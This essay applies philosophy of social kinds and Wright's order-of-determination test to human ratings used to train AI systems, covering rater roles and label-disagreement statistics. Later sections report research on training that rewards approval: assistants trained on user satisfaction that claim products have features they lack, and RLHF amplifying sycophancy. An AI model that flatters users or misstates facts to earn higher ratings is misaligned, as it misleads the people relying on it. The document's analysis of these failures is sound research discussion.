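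Khalidi distinguishes social kinds by asking whether the kind needs people to have thoughts about it, and whether each instance does:

| Examples | Must people have the concept for the kind to exist? | Must people apply it to each instance? |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, racism | No | No |
| Money, war | Yes | No |
| Permanent resident, prime minister | Yes | Yes |

Searle would have put war in the bottom row. He imagines a cocktail party in Paris that gets out of hand and kills more people than the battle of Austerlitz, and says it would still not be a war, because nobody thinks it is one. Khalidi disagrees. He thinks a border skirmish could grow into a war without anyone regarding it as one, and that everyone at the party could be wrong to call it a party. That seems right, because the number of troops and the length of the fighting also help make something a war.

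Some philosophers think even money depends less on acceptance than Searle supposes. According to Hindriks, Francesco Guala holds that something is money only if it functions as money. On this view, when hyperinflation makes a currency worthless and people trade with something else, the old notes are no longer money, even if they remain the official currency and everyone calls them money. In *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, Mäki (2021) also denies that we can understand money in general through collective belief or acceptance, though he allows that Searle's account may help with particular currencies.

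Guala's example suggests that a note can be official currency without being used as money. Acceptance of the legal rules settles whether a note is official currency, but it works as money only if people are willing to trade with it. On Guala's account, money still depends on people's preferences and expectations, since they use it because they expect others to, but it doesn't depend on any judgment that the notes are money.

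### The scorer's last word

Many institutions give one person the power to apply the rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examines this power in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He describes a game that people at first play without an official scorer. They apply the scoring rule themselves and usually agree. Later they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. Someone might now say that "the score is what the scorer says it is".

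Hart thinks "the score is what the scorer says it is" is true if it means that nobody can challenge the scorer's rulings, but false if it means that there is no scoring rule apart from the scorer's choices. People could play a game without such a rule, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion", but it would be a different game. Suppose a cricket scorer records a run when the batsman never moved. The run counts towards the result, but the scorer has made a mistake. In scorer's discretion this could not be a mistake, because there would be no rule for the scorer to misapply.

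The players can therefore still say what the score ought to be. A player who says "That wasn't a run" is applying the same rule as the scorer, though without any official effect. Because she is applying the rule rather than predicting the scorer's ruling, that ruling doesn't prove her wrong. In the game of scorer's discretion, she could only predict the ruling.

The rule still depends on acceptance. The players can tolerate an occasional bad ruling and still be playing cricket, but if the scorer constantly ignores the rule and the players go along with it, they are now playing a game of scorer's discretion. The rule has a clear core, but at its edges the scorer has to choose. As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains, Hart thinks that judges also have some discretion, but denies that this turns their work into scorer's discretion.

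It is easy to confuse three ideas here:

- **Finality:** nobody has the power to overturn the ruling.
- **Infallibility:** the official cannot be mistaken.
- **Constitution:** the ruling itself makes something the case.

Suppose a football referee awards a goal because he doesn't notice that the striker is offside. His ruling is final, and it constitutes the score of 1–0. But he is still fallible, since he was wrong about where the striker stood and his ruling did not change that. Hindriks adds that the referee's power has limits, since there would be no goal if he called one while the ball was in midfield.

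He also points out that the score would change if a bribed referee awarded a goal he didn't believe was valid. The score therefore depends on the referee's call, not his judgment, so it is not judgment-dependent in Wright's sense.

A ruling can constitute a fact without being final. In a match with video review, a goal may count until another official cancels it. A final ruling can also fail to constitute the fact it is about. If the highest court upholds a murder conviction, the defendant is legally a murderer, but the ruling doesn't make it true that he killed anyone. Khalidi's example of permanent residents includes both a fact that an official decision constitutes and one that it doesn't. If officials refuse an applicant because they wrongly think she has a criminal record, she is not a permanent resident, but she still has no criminal record.

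### Spelling, house style and legal validity

Readers can try sorting three further cases by asking what fixes the standard and whether everyone could be wrong about a particular item.

No official body controls English spelling. "Accommodate" has two *m*s because people who write English accept that it does, and "color" is correct in the United States but not in Britain because different groups accept different forms. Someone who thinks "accomodate" is correct is wrong, however common the mistake is, though the form would become correct if people came to accept it as standard. Overlooking an error is different from accepting it, so "accomodate" on page 200 of a novel is still a misprint even if every reader misses it. Collective acceptance therefore determines which spellings are correct, and individual judgments track it.

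House style is the set of conventions a publisher follows, such as writing "per cent" as two words. An authority sets these conventions by declaring them, and can change them by announcing a new rule. The whole staff could miss a "percent" in Monday's paper, and it would still be wrong. But if the style guide doesn't cover a new word, the chief editor's ruling makes a style correct, because there was no earlier answer for her to find. She could also delegate such decisions, as an AI company might authorise raters to settle points of style.

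A rule is legally valid if it is part of the law of some place, whether or not it is a good rule. Hart's example of a basic standard, which British officials accepted when he was writing, is that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. An Act is valid because it meets this standard, so it may still be valid when nobody remembers it. Mitchell Berman (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024) similarly argues that legal practices ground a legal system's fundamental norms. These norms, together with the facts they make relevant, determine further norms that people in the system may know nothing about.

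Berman discusses an objection to this picture from Ronald Dworkin. American judges disagree deeply about how to interpret their constitution, so if fundamental norms required a consensus among judges, there would be far less law than most people think. Berman answers that practices can ground norms without a consensus. Dworkin and others think that moral facts also help determine the law. If they are right, acceptance fixes only part of the standard.

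On Hart's view, officials' acceptance fixes the basic standard of legal validity, and most judgments about a particular rule's validity track whether it meets that standard. In borderline cases, there may be no settled answer for a judgment to track. Suppose Parliament passed an Act making any future law on engineers' pay subject to the Engineers' Union's approval. Hart thinks it is unclear whether this would bind later Parliaments, and that a court's decision on the question would make the law definite on that point. When the highest court gets a clear point wrong, its decision stands until legislation changes it, but lawyers can still correctly say that the court misread the existing law.

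## How does the test sort AI training tasks?

In Hart's game of scorer's discretion, the score is whatever the scorer says it is, whereas a cricket scorer can get the score wrong. Companies that pay raters to score a chatbot's answers also need to know which kind of scoring each task involves. The same rater may be able to misjudge whether an answer is true but hardly able to misjudge whether it amuses her. Wright's order-of-determination test offers a way to sort tasks by this difference. Most papers on AI training don't mention the test, so what follows is a philosophical analysis of these tasks, not an account of how developers think about them.

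The table below gives a provisional biconditional for each task. The rating determines the quality only if the biconditional passes Wright's four conditions: people can know it by reflection, the C-conditions are substantial, they don't presuppose which outputs have the quality, and nothing else better explains why the ratings match the quality. For each quality marked "tracks", the biconditional fails the test and we also have some way of finding out that the raters were wrong. Failing the test doesn't by itself prove that a rating tracks anything.

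| Task | Provisional biconditional | What decides | The rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | If a mathematician reads the proof carefully, it is valid if and only if she judges that it is. | A priority fails | Tracks |
| Code | If a programmer reads the code and runs the unit tests, it works if and only if she judges that it does. | A priority fails | Tracks |
| Factual answer | If an attentive rater looks the matter up, the answer is true if and only if she judges that it is. | A priority fails | Tracks |
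| Faithful summary | If a careful reader has the source in front of her, the summary is faithful if and only if she judges that it is. | A priority fails | Tracks |
| Health advice | If a patient has heard the risks, the advice is good for him if and only if he judges that it is. | A priority fails for the medical facts, but his own concerns help settle the rest | Both, by part |
| Merging a code change | If a maintainer reviews the change, it is fit to merge if and only if she judges that it is. | A priority fails for whether it works, but she sets some of the standards | Both, by part |
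| Offensiveness to a community | If its members understand the reply, it is offensive to them if and only if they judge that it is. | Whether the judge is the community or one member | The community's reactions determine; one rater's label tracks |
| Funny line | If a listener understands the line and hasn't heard it before, it is funny to her if and only if she judges that it is. | The extremal condition | Determines, through her amusement |
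| Preferred format | If a user has looked at both formats, the table suits her better if and only if she judges that it does. | Whether the rater is the user | Determines if she is; otherwise tracks |

### Proofs, code, facts and summaries

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If a mathematician accepts a proof and the assistant finds a gap in it, we trust the assistant, just as we trust a ruler over how a floor tile looks. We know only from experience how often careful readers miss such gaps. The assistant's acceptance doesn't make a proof valid, since a bug could lead it to accept an invalid one. It doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one somebody wanted to prove. If the question was about all whole numbers and the formal version covers only the positive ones, a person has to notice the difference.

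Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the results. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such tests go wrong. Tests that cover too little let incorrect code pass, and tests that require a particular function name or error message reject code that works. Both count as mistakes because whether code works is a separate question from whether it passes the tests.

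Suppose a rater has to judge a factual answer stating that Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494. She may look it up attentively and still find a website with the wrong year. We could add a C-condition that her source is correct, but that would presuppose the answer.

Summaries are slightly harder to sort, because what a text means depends on how people use its language. Still, if a summary of long council minutes wrongly drops a "not", it is unfaithful even if every reader overlooks the mistake. Which points it should include, however, depends on what the reader wants it for. In a 2020 paper that Coyne quotes, Stiennon and colleagues set out to train a model to write summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments". Their judgments could perhaps determine which points were worth including, but they could not make a summary faithful.

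Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, would object to sorting tasks this way. They argue that the ground truth in machine learning is "essentially a construct of human consensus" and doesn't exist independently of the minds of developers and raters. This is true of the labels in a dataset, which exist because people wrote them. But a bone may still be broken even if three radiologists label its X-ray "no fracture". The objection is stronger for the social categories that Smart and colleagues mainly discuss, because the way people classify one another can change what there is to classify.

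### Offence, jokes and formats

It is hard to imagine a reply being offensive to a community whose members understand it perfectly and don't mind it. So the biconditional is plausible if "they" refers to the members in general. It is false if "they" refers to a single member, who may be unusually thick-skinned. When she labels a reply inoffensive, she is reporting on a standard that the members set together.

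The word "offensive" also has a moral use. Someone who calls a joke offensive even though everyone at the party enjoyed it is not describing the guests' reactions. We would need a morally suitable judge to identify offensiveness in this sense, and the independence condition would fail as it did for Jones's remark.

Judgments about whether a joke is funny may not meet the extremal condition. A listener's judgment that a line is funny to her may be correct because she is aware of her own amusement. Her amusement would then make the line funny to her, and her judgment would only track it, much as a judgment about pain tracks the pain. Strictly, funniness would be response-dependent but not judgment-dependent. This makes little difference to a developer, who can't find any fact about the line that would show the listener is wrong.

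A user who compares a table with a bulleted list may already have a preference or may form one when asked. Either way, her preference is the standard, so a hired rater who guesses which format she would like can be wrong.

### Values and beliefs in one score

Suppose an eighty-year-old man asks a chatbot whether he should have his knee replaced. The risk of infection doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, but whether months of recovery are worth being able to garden again depends partly on what he cares about. So when he judges the advice, he is partly judging facts he could be wrong about and partly helping to determine what is good for him. A hired rater who judges the same advice can only track the facts and what is good for the man, because the rater's opinion helps determine neither.

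Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical model that separates these parts. On their model, a person cares about certain features of what an AI system does, and each feature has a weight that represents how much she values it. Simplified, the model is this:

*true value = the sum, over all features, of (how far the feature is present × its weight)*

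*rating = the sum, over all features, of (how far the rater believes it is present × its weight)*

The weights are the same in both lines, so a rating can go wrong only through the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré give the example of an early experiment in which an AI system had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré suggest working out what the evaluators believed they saw and treating the reward as a rating of that. A developer could then use the same ratings to learn that people value grasping.

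The model assumes that the rater's own weights are right. That is reasonable when someone rates a robot that works for her. But a young rater assessing the advice about the knee might be right about every medical fact and still give too little weight to gardening.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests AI coding systems, but developers could use the same kind of grading as a reward in training. Its tasks come from open-source projects, where maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge. More than 20 developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change gets zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted score. At the launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%.

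Merging is an act, like a referee's award of a goal, so the maintainer's decision makes the change part of the program, but it doesn't make the change fit to merge. Cognition found that merged changes often mishandled unusual cases, and an AI agent discovered a security vulnerability in one merged change. For 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the merged change.

The criteria are of both kinds. The new version puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, an issue may describe a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug. A maintainer can be wrong about whether the second bug exists, but whether a contributor should fix it without instructions depends more on what the maintainer expects of contributors.

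Lu and colleagues, who describe the grading method that the new version largely keeps, write that the maintainers "define what 'mergeable' means in their repo". One of their examples shows that this is only partly true. The task was to write a function that prints warnings and to use it for every warning in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, but the change failed a blocking criterion because somebody might later alter the function to send warnings elsewhere, and the other lines would not be sent there. Whether such an alteration would miss those lines is a fact about the code, and the maintainer could have misjudged it. How serious the risk is, and whether it should block a merge or only lower the score, is largely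 for the maintainer to decide.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives some idea of how much the second part matters. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for three projects, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency among reviewers. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems.

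For the adjustment, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR takes this as a sign that the last stage of acceptance is partly subjective. It could also be a sign of poor C-conditions, because the reviewers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and were looking at old versions of the code. The maintainers may also expect more now than when the projects merged these changes, in which case the merges and the later rejections may both have been correct.

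### Coyne's three roles for raters

Coyne asks why the designers of an AI system should pay attention to a rater's judgment, and gives three possible answers.

Raters may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. A rater should then answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule her whenever they disagree.

Raters may provide *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. In that case, designers who disagree with the raters have a reason to reconsider.

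Raters may instead have *authority*, meaning that designers should follow their decision because of who the raters are, even if the designers aren't persuaded by it. Coyne doesn't think anyone gets this authority just by taking a job as a rater. He suggests a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to let them decide.

These roles have different consequences for how a company should run the work:

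| Raters' role | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine their ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' own labels, or with one another | A single yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement with one another | A single yes or no is usually enough |
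| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know its views well | Neither kind of agreement | The percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither kind of agreement | Whatever is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The case for settling factual questions by majority vote goes back to a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 78% of the time, and larger groups do better. This argument applies only when there is a fact for the raters to be right about. If 30% of a community finds a word offensive, a majority vote would record it as inoffensive and lose the information the designers wanted.

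Coyne illustrates the first two roles with papers from 2022. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They marked down candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Both practices treat the raters' role as extension. But the researchers also asked candidates how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which matters more if raters are a source of evidence. In their instructions, they asked for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs but did not make clear whose idea of harmlessness to apply.

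Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They chose raters for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne reads this as an example of the evidence model, though he notes that the researchers also discussed hard cases with the raters. His reading is plausible, but pooling judgments provides good evidence only if the raters are answering the same question. If one rater takes "harmless" to mean "not dangerous" and another takes it to mean "not rude", the majority view may not be evidence about either.

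Coyne recommends using a separate procedure for each quality being rated. For example, he would have raters extend the designers' judgment on a chatbot's tone, but give evidence on whether a dosage is correct. This fits the conclusion that many ratings combine different kinds of qualities, since a single "helpfulness" score can mix correctness with wordiness.

### A right to decide

Authority in Coyne's sense is mainly a right to settle what people should *do*, so it differs from Wright's idea that judgments determine the facts, even though in both cases somebody's word settles a question. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He thinks the public should have a binding say in this, although there is a fact about who won. If a representative group voted that the chatbot should decline, the company would have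 a reason to make it decline, but the vote would not change who won.

A community's reactions can make a song lyric offensive to its members without giving them a right to decide whether a chatbot may quote it. The designers might let the chatbot quote the lyric when asked about the song's history, knowing that some people will mind. Coyne says that a community's beliefs constitute what is offensive, yet he classifies raters' judgments of offensiveness as evidence. These claims are consistent because each rater gives evidence about a standard that the community sets together.

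People with authority also determine the right answer when they have a right to set the standard itself, as an editor does with house style. Coyne makes a similar claim when he writes that raters with authority have some right to determine what counts as "harmful", as long as their view is reasonable. A vote could settle what the word means in a company's rules, but it could not make mixing bleach with ammonia safe.

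### When approval rises and quality falls

Training makes highly rated outputs more common. If ratings track quality rather than determine it, training can raise them either by improving the outputs or by exploiting whatever misleads the raters.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied this with shopping assistants built on two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A customer asks for a product with some feature, and only the assistant can see the product's details. Training on immediate user satisfaction raised the share of top ratings by 48%, to more than 80% of replies. But the table below, for the Llama 3 model, shows how often the assistant said that the cheapest product had the feature:

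| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused it about the products. Misleading the customer with true statements also came to do her nearly twice as much harm, as measured by how well her purchase met her needs.

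We can say that these assistants got worse because whether a camera has a feature doesn't depend on how pleased the customer feels when she hears about it. If satisfaction were the quality that mattered, they would have improved. The customer also rated the conversation before she could use the camera, so she was in a poor position to judge advice about what to buy.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth, is the best-known case. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

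Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias in ratings can grow. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible response *y* by a factor that depends on its reward *r*(*y*):

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If agreeing earns a reward of 2 and correcting earns 1, the trained model agrees about 40% of the time with β = 1 and about 65% with β = 2. The raters' bias is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the stronger training.

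To see how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they picked the best-scoring of several replies to these questions, sycophancy increased with the number of replies to choose from. On the remaining questions it decreased, so selecting for high scores makes a model more truthful where correct replies score higher.

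The researchers note that when a proof checker or unit tests reward errors, somebody has specified the check badly. When a reward model trained on human preferences favours errors, it may still be predicting exactly what raters prefer. In that case, collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, because the mistake is treating preference as a measure of truth. A majority vote would not help either if the raters share the user's misconception, because Condorcet's argument requires their mistakes to be independent.

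Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias will be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because she is likely to favour replies that match her own belief. If they are right, the same person can be the best rater of one quality and the worst of another. For example, the user is the best judge of whether she wanted a table, but someone else should judge whether she was right about the treaty.

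Advice about personal conflicts is harder to sort. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one, people read about a quarrel and imagined it was theirs. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that didn't simply take their side. The sycophantic replies also made them surer that they were in the right, by 62% in the imagined cases and 25% in the real ones. Their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% and 10%, respectively.

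For the imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues could compare the advice with the verdict of an online community, which had judged that the person was in the wrong. They had no such verdict on the real conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right, so the experiments don't show that the highly rated advice on those conflicts was worse. A reader can reasonably call it bad based on a moral view about apologies and other people's feelings, but that view is not a check like the camera's specifications. The experiments do show that people rate advice higher when it takes their side. If the quality of advice about a quarrel depends at all on the other person in it, the recipient's rating alone can't determine that quality.

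### When the reaction is the quality

A model that learns to write lines that make more people laugh has become funnier to those people. Being funny to them just means making them laugh, so if the raters judge under good conditions, their approval can't diverge from quality the way it did for the shopping assistant.

Those conditions are easily disrupted. A rater who has just read 200 jokes may find nothing funny. Another may not know the idiom a pun depends on, or may have seen the same pun an hour ago. Their low ratings are mistakes even about what is funny to them. Developers can reduce these mistakes by giving raters fewer jokes at a time and removing duplicates. Hiring someone with a better sense of humour would not help unless the developers had changed the audience the jokes are for.

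A reward model reintroduces the other kind of error, because its score is a prediction of how people would react. Training may therefore produce jokes that score highly but that nobody enjoys. Successful training can also undermine the C-conditions, because if a chatbot tells everyone its best joke, users will soon have heard it before.

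## Can data on rater disagreement show whether a task has one right answer?

Developers often collect thousands of ratings before anyone has asked what kind of quality the raters are judging. It would be useful if they could work this out from the ratings. If raters mostly disagree about a few confusing items, there may be one right answer that they sometimes miss, but raters who disagree with each other in the same way on every item may be applying different standards.

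### From one true label to several

Statisticians at first treated disagreement as error. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with patient records, where several doctors may record different answers for the same patient and often nobody knows the true one. Their method estimates how often each doctor makes each kind of error, counting any departure from the estimated true answer as an error. It starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and uses it to estimate the doctors' error rates. It then revises the guess by giving more weight to the doctors who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

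In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts that there is one right answer to questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but not to whether a comment is toxic. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all be right. Raters also make mistakes, and Plank calls separating these from legitimate variation an important challenge.

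The same problem arises with the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), raters disagreed about over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, and fewer than a quarter of these disagreements came purely from errors. Yet the major public datasets either have one rater per example or merge several raters' answers into one label.

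Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, take an in-between position that each group of raters has its own correct label. They tested this on simulated data from 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority group. As the two groups differed on more items, methods that assume one truth still recovered the majority's labels but missed more of the minority's. Their method recovered most of both. But they had built a separate truth for each group into the simulation, so the result shows that their method can find such truths where they exist, but not whether real groups have them.

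### One truth for each item, or one for each rater

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express both views as equations and propose a way to find out which fits a given task better. If each item has a single truth, the equation is:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here *Y* is the label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t*, and μ is the item's true label. The other terms are sources of error:

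- β is the difficulty of the item, which affects everyone.
- ρ is a lasting tendency of the rater. Someone with no medical knowledge might always get a claim about vitamin D wrong.
- σ is a passing influence. A tired rater might say once that Venus is further from the Sun than the Earth is.

(Labels are usually categories, not numbers, so Chew and colleagues apply the sum to a rater's underlying tendency to give the correct label and convert it to a probability.)

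To allow each rater a truth of her own, they replace μ<sub>j</sub> with:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

The new term, δ, is the stable difference between how this rater interprets the item and how people in general do. Suppose one rater always labels "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. Under the first equation, at least one of them is making errors, but under the second, both may be right. The second equation keeps the error terms because a rater can still give a label she wouldn't stand by.

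If each rater labels each item only once, we can't distinguish δ from σ, since a considered opinion and a slip of attention produce the same label. Chew and colleagues therefore use data with a second round, in which raters judge whether the labels from the first round make sense. They model the chance that a judge accepts a label as follows:

*log-odds of acceptance = constant + labeller's effect + judge's effect + item's effect + effect of this labeller–judge pair*

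They then compare how much each kind of effect varies. If there is one truth and some items are hard, the variance between items should be much larger than the other variances. If each rater has their own truth, the variance between raters and between pairs should be much larger than that between items.

### Three raters and four items

Suppose Ines, Jack and Kofi each label four comments as rude, neutral or friendly, and give a short reason for each label. Later, each judges the other two's labels, which makes six judgments per comment and 24 in all. In both cases below, half the judgments are rejections.

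| Rejections | Hard items | Different standards |
|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 (out of 6) | 0 | 3 |
| Comment 2 (out of 6) | 0 | 3 |
| Comment 3 (out of 6) | 6 | 3 |
| Comment 4 (out of 6) | 6 | 3 |
| Between Ines and Jack (out of 8) | 4 | 0 |
| Between Ines and Kofi (out of 8) | 4 | 6 |
| Between Jack and Kofi (out of 8) | 4 | 6 |

In the first case, we can predict a rejection from the comment alone, regardless of who is judging whom. Perhaps comments 3 and 4 are too garbled to classify. In the second case, knowing the comment doesn't help us predict a rejection, but knowing who is judging whom helps a great deal. Ines and Jack accept all of each other's labels and reject all of Kofi's, while he rejects one of theirs on every comment. The overall rate of agreement would be the same in both cases.

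### The VariErr case study

Chew and colleagues applied their method to a dataset that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues created to separate errors from legitimate variation (*VariErr NLI*, 2024). In the task, called natural language inference, raters read a premise, assume it is true, and decide whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. Four raters gave 500 items a total of 1,933 labels, each with an explanation. In a second round, the same four people judged all the labels, including their own, without being told whose they were. Chew and colleagues say the second round came two months after the first, but Weber-Genzel and colleagues say only that the gap was a month or longer.

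In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second sentence is that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters answered "neither", because the premise gives no upper limit. One rater answered that the second sentence follows from the premise and another that it contradicts the premise, but both later rejected their own labels. Of the three raters who had not chosen "contradiction", two accepted that label, although the rater who chose it had rejected it.

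When Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed every label that the rater who gave it had later rejected, agreement among the raters rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement was therefore error by the raters' own standards, but much of it remained.

Chew and colleagues fitted three models. The first counts a label as an error if it differs from the consensus, which is the label that received the most acceptances in the second round. The second counts a label as an error if the person who gave it later rejected it. The third is the diagnostic for labellers and judges. The variances were:

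| What the model predicts | Items | Labellers | Judges | Labeller–judge pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | – | – |
| A rater rejects her own label | 0.00 | 1.41 | – | – |
| A judge accepts a label | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.23 |

The first model also has a variance of 0.05 between "trials", but these are two ways of scoring the same label, so the figure doesn't measure how much a rater's answers vary from day to day.

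The first two rows use the same labels, but errors depend mainly on the item when we measure them against the consensus and almost entirely on the rater when we measure them against the rater's own later opinion.

Ambiguous items show a similar reversal. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times higher for these items, but the odds that a rater rejected her own label were about a third lower. Chew and colleagues suggest that raters found their own decisions about ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. They may be right, but the pattern partly follows from the definition, because an item counts as ambiguous if raters accepted more than one label for it. A rater who gives an unusual label and later accepts it helps make the item ambiguous. If she rejects the label and nobody else accepts it, the item may not count as ambiguous.

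Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single truth. They emphasise that the differences between raters lasted and that certain pairs of raters consistently accepted or rejected each other's labels.

The figures seem more mixed than this. By their own standard, the variance for labellers and pairs should be much larger than the variance for items, but both are smaller. Only the variance between judges is larger than the variance for items, and only slightly. A judge's effect measures how readily she accepts labels in general, and two judges can agree about the right answers while differing in how strict they are. Differences in strictness probably also explain much of the 1.41 in the second row, since judges found the four raters' labels about equally acceptable. In four of the 16 pairs, a rater judged her own labels, so some of the 0.23 may come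 from raters favouring their own work.

Estimates based on four people are also very uncertain. And Weber-Genzel and colleagues used items that other researchers had collected because people disagreed about them. Leaving out the easy items may have made the rest more alike and so reduced the variance between items.

### Jokes, paintings and faces

In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) reanalysed ratings on more subjective tasks. In one dataset, 11,067 people rated how funny they found up to 150 jokes. Differences between the jokes' average scores accounted for 8% of the variance. After Higashi removed both these differences and differences in how generous the raters were, 60% of the variance remained.

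That 60% includes both personal taste and noise. Some of it must be taste, because seeing 20 of a person's ratings helped Higashi predict the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.34 with the average of other people's ratings to 0.38 with a model that took account of the person's own.

Asking people to rate the same thing twice separates taste from noise more directly. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, raters who judged how dominant unfamiliar faces looked agreed fairly well with their own earlier ratings (a correlation of 0.62) but much less with one another (0.37). When they rated gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so they agreed with one another nearly as well as with themselves.

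Higashi points out that the size of the differences between people doesn't show what kind of differences they are. Two people may both prefer figurative paintings to abstract ones, one strongly and one slightly, or they may have opposite preferences. Among 553 people who rated artworks, 28% fell on the opposite side from the average along the main dimension, which was closely related to this preference. An average score would get the direction of their preference wrong. Preferences varied continuously from one extreme to the other, so these people didn't form a separate group.

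However, when 129 people, mostly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks, they differed from one another much less. The amount of variation therefore depends on both who the raters are and what they are rating. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reached a similar conclusion about harmful language, because the features that predicted raters' labels varied considerably across four datasets.

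Facial attractiveness was at the other extreme. Sixty raters in one dataset each scored 5,500 faces, and the average of other people's scores predicted an individual rater's scores with a correlation of 0.78. Adding 500 of that rater's own scores raised the correlation by only 0.001.

### Agreement and the order of determination

Low variance in ratings does not show that a task has one right answer. Ratings of attractiveness in that last dataset vary little, but few people think that a face would be attractive whether or not anyone was disposed to find it so. The raters may agree because they share a taste, or because a company selected raters whose judgments match its designers', as Coyne's extension model recommends. Agreement also does not establish cognitive command, which requires us to know by reflection that any dispute would involve a fault.

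Anthropologists have a method much like Dawid and Skene's for questions whose answer is what a group believes. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares it to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it. We could use it to find out what a village regards as a suitable wedding present, by giving more weight to the villagers who usually agree with the rest. With the same pattern of answers, the calculation could be the same for doctors' diagnoses, even though doctors' opinions don't make a patient ill in the way that villagers' attitudes make a present suitable.

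Stable disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Suppose half the members of a birdwatching club learned to identify two similar warblers from a field guide in which the names were swapped. Members who used the same guide will agree with one another and disagree with everyone else. The variance in agreement across pairs of members will be high, and no bird will be harder to identify than any other. Yet each bird belongs to one species, and a DNA test would show which half of the club is wrong.

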